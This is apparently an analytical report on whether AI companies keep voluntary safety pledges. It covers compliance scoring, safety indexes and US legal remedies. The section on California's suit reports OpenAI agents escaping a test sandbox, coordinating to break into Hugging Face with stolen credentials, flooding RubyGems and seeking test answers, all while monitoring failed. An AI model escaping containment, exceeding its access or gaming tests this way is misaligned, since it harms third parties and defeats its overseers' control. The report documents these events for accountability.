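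Like Google with its weapons pledge, Anthropic appears to have withdrawn its promise rather than broken it. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because their undertaking not to develop or deploy makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. However, the Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did, so a signatory can apparently weaken even the strongest undertaking this way.

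#### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework generally keeps its safeguards but allows an exception. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

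The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another company's model. If a rival's model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a refusal from OpenAI's model protects fewer people. Critics have objected to the clause, and Fortune's report on the criticism quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. Under these conditions, OpenAI could lower its figure to 45% and still be more protective than the rival, as long as OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk had barely increased. The least careful developer would then effectively set the minimum for OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Meta have similar flexibility. Google has said that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do, and Meta's threshold depends on what its model would "uniquely" enable,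 which could change if a rival had an equally dangerous model.

In one respect, OpenAI's clause is nevertheless easier to check than Anthropic's new policy, because OpenAI has to announce that it is using the exception and critics would know when to object. Under Anthropic's policy, lacking "strong evidence" about its competitors is enough for the company to go ahead without a delay.

#### Making revision harder

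A notice period would remove much of the advantage a company gains from timing a revision well. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If the policy had required six months' notice of any weakening, the old commitment on pausing would have remained in force until 24 August 2026. Governments, customers and employees would have had six months to respond, and Anthropic would have had to honour the commitment if a model had triggered it in that time.

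The delay should apply only to changes that weaken a promise, so that a company can still fix a newly discovered danger at once. It would sometimes be unclear whether a change weakens a promise. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross its threshold for automated research if they only kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. Anthropic considers this a better description of the danger, but it also means that fewer situations cross the threshold. Someone outside the company would need the authority to decide whether the delay applied.

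## Measuring whether companies keep their promises

The White House obtained eight promises from AI companies in 2023 but set up no way to check whether they were kept. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check by scoring the 16 signatories on what they had published. These were the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

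| Commitment | What each company promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying them | 2 | 34% |
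| Provenance | Help users recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish its models' abilities, limits, proper uses and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's permission.

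Some of these promises covered less than they appear to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's summary, notes that commitments mentioning particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In July 2023 that meant models better than GPT-4 or Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without any red-teaming and still keep its promise. The September version set the threshold at the company's own most advanced model instead, so a company behind its rivals could no longer exempt its best new model. Promises that mention no model, such as the one on societal risk research, have no such limit.

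The commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not cancel the commitments.

### How the scoring works

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it did what the passage describes, and zero otherwise. The scorers considered only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship at that date, without first checking whether it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

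Anthropic's result on weight security illustrates the procedure. The fuller version of the study by Wang and colleagues gives the test and the reason for each score:

| Indicator | What the company has to show | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure storage of weights | Controls that protect the weights in particular; general cloud security is not enough | Anthropic described controls meant to protect weights, including a rule that two people must approve access | 1 |
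| Insider threats | A programme to detect them that covers its models or AI services | Its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one | 1 |
| Limited access | Only staff who need the weights for their job can reach them | The policy discussed tools for managing access but did not say that they restricted access to weights | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%, on this commitment. It earned 24 of the 30 points overall, which gives it 80%.

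Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators count for more of the total score. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while third-party reporting has two and makes up 7%. In the published scores, this weighting puts Google ahead of Microsoft, 77% to 73%. If each commitment had the same weight, Microsoft would be slightly ahead, 74% to 72%.

The scorers also had to make many judgments. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%, when chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. The team settled the remaining 117 by discussion. Given that much disagreement, a difference of one or two points between companies, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic, means little.

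### What the study found

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that joined that September. Inflection was the exception among the early signatories, with 37%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap between the groups, since both had over 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. That seems likely, as the companies in the first group build large general-purpose models, while Palantir and Scale AI, in the second, mostly sell other things.

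The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone earned two of the four points for information sharing. Those two points account for about seven percentage points of the gap.

Weight security was the weakest area. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The zeros are less alarming for Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, because the study scored them on models whose weights anyone could download. The promise to protect unreleased weights applied to those models only until their release.

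The way Palantir is scored changes the average from 17% to 23%. The lower figure counts it as a zero, while the detailed tables give it full marks by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it does not develop frontier models. The same kind of default inflates the score for provenance. Half of the companies received every point automatically because their flagship models produced no audio or images. The other half averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

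### Whether silence should count as failure

The study's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclosed rather than what they did. The Brennan Center's review of the Munich election accord has the same weakness. Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights in 2024, since its business depended on them, but it lost the point because it had not clearly said so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored close to zero on them because it hadn't told anyone.

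Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer several replies. The companies made their promises publicly and say they favour transparency, so it is reasonable to judge them on what the public can see. Relying on the companies' own publications also lets the companies control their scores. Secrecy about security can be legitimate, but each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could reveal more without helping thieves.

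These are good reasons for companies to publish more, but weaker reasons for treating a score of zero as a broken promise. An average of 52% means that the public could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, but it does not show that they broke the other half.

The zeros also don't all mean the same thing. The scorers found no relevant evidence on insider threats at Apple, so nobody outside can tell whether the company has a programme to detect them. They did find that Apple's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, covered its computing system but not its AI models, which is evidence of an actual shortfall. Scoring each indicator as "shown", "contradicted" or "unknown" would distinguish these cases. Anthropic would then have two indicators shown and one unknown on weight security, so its true result would be between 67% and 100%.

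Asking companies directly is another way to fill the gaps. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review did this in 2024, and six of the first seven signatories answered. They had more evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than of information sharing or reports from outsiders. Wang and colleagues say their results largely match hers. This agreement gives some support to treating silence as a bad sign, because a company with good evidence could easily have given it to a journalist.

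The scores can be too generous as well. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the study notes that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, though membership required little of them. The scorers also had no way to check whether a company's claims were true.

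### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI, regardless of what they have promised. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence, which goes up to 3 June 2026, includes news reports, outside safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered.

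| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Change since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up from D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down from D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New to the index |

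Four of the eight companies in the previous edition got worse grades this time, and only Meta got a better one. Cumming (2025) announced the earlier edition for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

The survey revealed information that a search of public documents would have missed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta also provided information about how their staff can report concerns. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model. It disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before its staff start using a model widely. A company that had not disclosed this would have avoided the criticism, so any index that relies on voluntary disclosure gives companies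 some incentive to withhold information.

The Future of Life Institute treats weight security differently from Wang and colleagues. It does not assess how well companies protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose this. This is fairer to a company with good but secret security, but it also avoids penalizing a company with terrible security.

The institute has a stake in the subject because it campaigns for stricter rules on AI and drew up the Asilomar principles. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline both. However, the institute didn't award the grades itself, and two indicators are unlikely to explain the gap between a C+ and an F.

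#### When the promise itself changes

The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

Retreats like these can distort a compliance score. A company that promises eight weeks of outside testing and allows only four has broken its promise. If it first rewrites the promise to say four weeks, a reviewer who compares its conduct with the current text will record perfect compliance, though the testing is no better. The White House study avoids this problem because the 2023 text has not changed. Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so reviewers scoring those frameworks should compare a company's conduct with both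 the version in force when it first made the promise and the latest one.

### Reports under the Seoul and Hiroshima texts

Some promises are simple enough to check without a rubric, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the index had made this promise. By June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline, five of them had a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

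It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework. The index also lists Meta's framework as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The experts found that most frameworks lacked numerical thresholds and strong independent oversight. They graded Anthropic's highest, at B-, and gave xAI a D, partly because its framework doesn't connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI belatedly kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but the framework may not restrain it much.

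Since February 2025, organisations that develop advanced AI have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire under the Group of Seven's Hiroshima code. It covers seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incidents. The OECD publishes every answer in full, so readers can compare companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with blog posts and safety frameworks that each company organises in its own way. But filling in the questionnaire is voluntary, so a company that does not take part breaks no promise.

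The four checks give a fairly consistent picture of the companies that had signed the Seoul text:

| Company | White House score (evidence to December 2024) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Safety framework published by June 2026 | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | Yes | No |
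| xAI | Did not sign | F | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | No | No; based outside the G7 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | No | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead on all four measures, followed by Meta. But all four depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of responsible behavior. A company that publishes more will score higher on each measure than an equally responsible company that publishes less.

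The main difference between the White House study and the index is how good the leaders appear. OpenAI's 83% in the study sounds like success, while its C in the index sounds mediocre. The two results are compatible because a company can keep all its promises and still be unsafe if it promised too little. The study compares companies with a fairly modest text from 2023, and the index compares them with what seven experts consider adequate. For example, none of the eight White House commitments requires a plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people, but the index has an area on this subject, in which OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ and Meta an F.

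### Whether making a promise changes behaviour

None of these scores shows that the promises made a difference. OpenAI might have tested its models and paid outsiders to find flaws even if it had never made promises to the White House, since both practices protect its products. A researcher needs a comparison group to separate the effect of a promise from what would have happened anyway.

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill published *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem at work. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and others did not. The researchers found no evidence that seeing the code changed people's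 decisions.

The experiment suggests that reading a list of principles isn't enough to make people follow it, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI companies keep their promises. The participants made imaginary choices, had not promised to follow the code and faced no penalty for ignoring it. A company that signs a public pledge puts its reputation at risk and may assign someone to carry the pledge out. With only 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

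Better records would help show whether commitments change what companies do, since no one can randomly assign companies to sign a White House accord. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after making its commitments, partly to show whether it has changed anything. That would work best if the company had also described its existing practices when it signed. For instance, if a company already had an outside auditor in September 2026, its promise under the latest White House accord to hire one "by 31 December" did not change its practices.

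Comparing a company's practices before and after it signs could mislead, because practices such as red-teaming may spread through the industry for other reasons. A reviewer could compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, but there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

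## Suing over a broken promise

A poor compliance score has little effect on a company unless someone acts on it. In the United States, regulators, customers, investors and people whom a company has harmed can all go to court, but under different laws. Under most of these laws, a broken promise is grounds for a suit only if the promise misled someone, formed part of a contract or limited how a charity could use its money.

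| Legal route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Only the Federal Trade Commission | A misleading statement or omission that matters to reasonable consumers | An order to stop; large penalties mainly for violating an earlier order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private parties that lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and repayment; government plaintiffs can also win up to $2,500 per violation |
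| Public nuisance | Public officials; private parties with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An order to remove the hazard or pay for its removal |
| Contract | The other party, or an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit | A valid agreement and a breach | Usually compensation for the loss |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general; sometimes a donor | A charity used assets for something other than their charitable purpose | Return of the assets or a change in who controls them |
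| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, and in many cases intent | Compensation for investors' losses |
| California's computer crime law | The owner of the affected system or data | Knowing access without permission, and a loss | Compensation and court orders |

Public nuisance and computer crime claims don't depend on a promise, so they are useful when a company promised nothing or something too vague to break.

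### Deception under federal law

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which has three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices, such as whether to buy a product.

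The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the statement. Suppose Company X advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model for eight weeks, but X now gives the laboratory only four. Even if X's managers believe four weeks are enough, the advertisement is misleading, and a hospital choosing between suppliers might well care about the difference.

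#### From privacy policies to AI pledges

The FTC has applied this test to voluntary promises since the 1990s. Federal law did not require most websites to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the FTC treated it as a representation to consumers. In 1998 GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, settled allegations that it had disclosed members' information without permission after promising not to.

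A later case is a closer parallel to an AI pledge because it involved an industry code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The FTC cited Google's statements to those users and its membership in the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members promise to disclose how they collect data.

The same reasoning could apply to the 2023 White House commitments. The companies announced them publicly, and some cover conduct that customers might care about, such as testing by outside experts. If a company left that promise on its website while releasing new models without any such tests, it would be telling customers something untrue.

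The argument is stronger for some commitments than for others. A buyer might choose a model because outsiders had tested it, but probably wouldn't choose one because its maker supported cancer research. A company could also argue that the promise did not cover its model, since several of the 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than the frontier of the time. A company that stays silent, which Wang and colleagues scored as zero, does not necessarily mislead anyone.

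The FTC's remedies for a first broken promise are weak. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its usual method of going directly to federal court to recover money for consumers. A first case therefore often ends in a consent order, typically lasting 20 years, in which the company agrees to change its conduct. The order can make a voluntary commitment binding, because the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order. Google's $22.5 million payment also came under an earlier order.

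The privacy cases are also relevant to companies that rewrite a promise before breaking it. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with changing its privacy policy and then applying the new version to information it had collected under the old one. An AI company that weakens its safety framework is in a better position than Gateway was, because the public usually hasn't given it anything in exchange for the old version. A business that had paid for a year's service in reliance on the old version would have a stronger complaint.

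#### The FTC's demands in 2026

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

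The FTC can use these demands to get the internal records that Wang and colleagues lacked. The demands are not accusations, and the agency may close the inquiry without bringing a case.

The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force behind the December deadlines in the White House accord. The FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case if one of the six companies falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, but section 5 would be much less help if the company openly admitted that it had missed the deadline.

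### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a US state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

OpenAI had disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The company's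 logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

By late July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report on the break-in, while OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In August, OpenAI said that the agents had been looking for answers to their test questions. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, so Bonta turned to older, more general laws.

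#### The assurances and the alleged conduct

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta contrasts what OpenAI told the public with what he believes it did:

| What OpenAI told the public, in the state's summary | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
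| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and hundreds of agents got out |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and training, and did not follow its own internal policies |

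The first alleged warning signs came in May and June, when the state says OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki.

These episodes could matter more than the break-in itself. One failure doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about its monitoring. But if OpenAI knew by June that its agents were getting out and kept assuring the public that they could not, the later assurances would be hard to defend. The phrase "ignored or missed" leaves open whether OpenAI knew. Its monitoring was poor if it missed the signs, but if it ignored them, it also knew that its assurances were wrong.

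Bonta also alleges that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also notes that Bonta's press release refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but the complaint counts more than 80 losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The complaint's count could therefore include agents that exceeded their instructions inside OpenAI's network but harmed no one outside the company.

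No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged the escape, the break-in and the failure of the controls that should have isolated its models. Its chief scientist has also admitted that it was not monitoring the model involved, which is hard to reconcile with any promise of constant oversight. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, that it broke its own policies and that it knew its test environment was unsafe. Bonta pleads these points "on information and belief", the usual wording for facts that a plaintiff does not know directly.

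#### The two legal grounds

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and protects consumers as well as competitors. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so the attorney general does not have to find a customer who lost money by believing OpenAI.

California's courts have applied this law to a company's claims about its own ethics. After Nike defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities, an activist named Marc Kasky sued, alleging that the claims were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. A company therefore can't assume that a promise is exempt from the law just because it appeared in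 a blog post instead of an advertisement.

Public nuisance is an old doctrine that governments have used against blocked roads and polluted rivers. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. The companies eventually settled for $305 million to pay for making homes safe.

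Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers every computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. The paint companies are an imperfect precedent because the hazard they had sold was still on people's walls. OpenAI could reply that it has fixed the environment the agents escaped from, and that a risk of future attacks is not a present interference. Bonta will probably cite the other incidents as evidence that the danger continues.

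The nuisance claim does not rely on OpenAI's assurances. If a judge found them too vague to deceive anyone, the state could still win by proving that the testing was dangerous. Conversely, a misleading safety claim can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if nobody gets hurt.

#### What the state could win

The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing and monitoring, make it give up profits from the alleged practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the company it controls.

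The size of the penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a negligible amount for OpenAI. If each of a million misled Californians counted once, the total would be $5 billion. California courts have used large counts before. In a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, they counted individual brochures and other misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million in 2022.

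A court order on testing might affect OpenAI more than a penalty would. If the order required OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the internet, a judge could enforce that duty and punish the company for disobeying. OpenAI's original assurances had no enforcer and carried no punishment if broken.

#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He described most of the incidents as low in severity, with little or no impact. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last claim and accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material.

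The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their models. This supports OpenAI's complaint about fairness but is a weak defence against the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's statements matched its own conduct. It might even help the state's nuisance claim, because if every laboratory knew that agents tend to escape, it is easier to argue, as Bonta does, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

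#### Other state suits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over harm from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive practices and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The suit has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, as PPC Land (2026) reported. By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, according to Boone. Deception is easier to argue in these cases than in California's, because parents who let a child use a chatbot may have chosen it because it was advertised as safe.

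Other states have so far only asked questions about the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced one such joint request in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Obstacles to a deception claim

Courts often dismiss vague praise as puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable person would take literally. Statements about ethics are particularly likely to be dismissed this way. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive resigned over violations of the company's ethics code, which he had publicly promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them and described such codes as "inherently aspirational". A court would probably also treat "we take safety seriously" as puffery, but "two people must approve access to our model weights" is a statement of fact.

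A company that says "we will hire an auditor" and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied, because it may have meant what it said. The plaintiff usually has to show that the company never intended to keep its promise, or that it kept repeating the promise after abandoning it. Statements in the present tense, such as "we monitor every test", are easier to challenge because they are true or false on the day the company makes them.

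Some earlier promises illustrate the difference that wording makes:

| Statement | Prospects for a deception claim |
|---|---|
| The six companies in the White House accord will run "robust internal controls" | Poor, unless a company has almost no controls; "robust" is close to puffery |
| OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level | Poor; an honest expectation can turn out wrong |
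| Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" | Poor; Anthropic has warned readers not to treat them as promises |
| OpenAI does not accept political advertising during the 2026 election cycle | Good if it secretly did; the statement is specific and easy to check |

Private plaintiffs suing under the fraud branch of California's Unfair Competition Law generally also have to show reliance, meaning that they believed the company's statement and acted on it. Few people read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot. The victims of an AI accident may also be strangers to the company who never relied on its statements. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face whether or not anyone there had read OpenAI's assurances.

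A company can also avoid liability by saying less. After the court's ruling in *Kasky*, Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories, and it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. If enforcement becomes stronger, an AI developer's lawyers might advise it to replace "we will test every model for eight weeks" with "we value rigorous testing", which is almost impossible to breach. Customers can resist this by insisting on specific promises in their contracts, and legislators can require companies to publish such promises.

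### Contracts

A contract normally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise. A pledge to the public usually doesn't meet this requirement, because the public gives nothing in return. A court may still enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but reliance is again hard to prove.

The same promise becomes much stronger in a sales agreement. Suppose a bank pays Company X $10 million a year for a model, and the contract requires eight weeks of outside testing before each upgrade. If X skips the tests, the bank can cancel or sue for its losses without having to show that X meant to deceive it. But if the untested model happens to work perfectly, the bank may have few losses and win almost nothing, even though X risked everyone else's safety.

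The parties to a contract can agree in advance how much a breach will cost. The charity in the earlier redraft of Asilomar principle 17 could use such a clause to collect $5 million for each week of failed tests. X would have to sign a contract with someone, such as the testing laboratory, that clearly gives the charity the right to sue. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but may refuse to enforce one that serves only as a punishment. The drafters should therefore record how they arrived at $5 million, for instance from the cost of warning voters about the fakes.

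### Charitable trust and *Musk v. OpenAI*

If people give money to a charity for a stated purpose, the charity can't simply spend it on something else. Elon Musk relied on this principle when he sued OpenAI, which he helped found as a nonprofit in 2015. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its founding mission and profiting from doing so. Both disputed this.

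The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They got no further than the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. She dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

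OpenAI therefore won the case, but the court did not find that the company had kept its founding promise. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* calls a verdict on a time limit "a statement about timing, not purpose".

The time limit is a particular problem when a company abandons a promise in stages. Musk had three years to sue and did so in August 2024. OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and completed its restructuring in 2025. A donor may have little to complain about after the first small change, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last one.

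### Conditions from the attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they are usually better placed than donors to enforce a charity's purpose. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). That same month his office declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI because it did not see how the suit served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025).

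Bonta instead negotiated. OpenAI wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a stated public purpose, and it needed California and Delaware not to object. In 2025 it signed a binding agreement with California that included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar conditions that October:

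- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint those directors.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

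These conditions do better on the five questions than any of the pledges. They bind a named company to specific acts, and a public official who receives notice of changes can go to court over a breach. But they mostly concern who makes decisions, and they leave the committee to judge how much safety is enough. The power to halt a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because it came from experimental models during testing.

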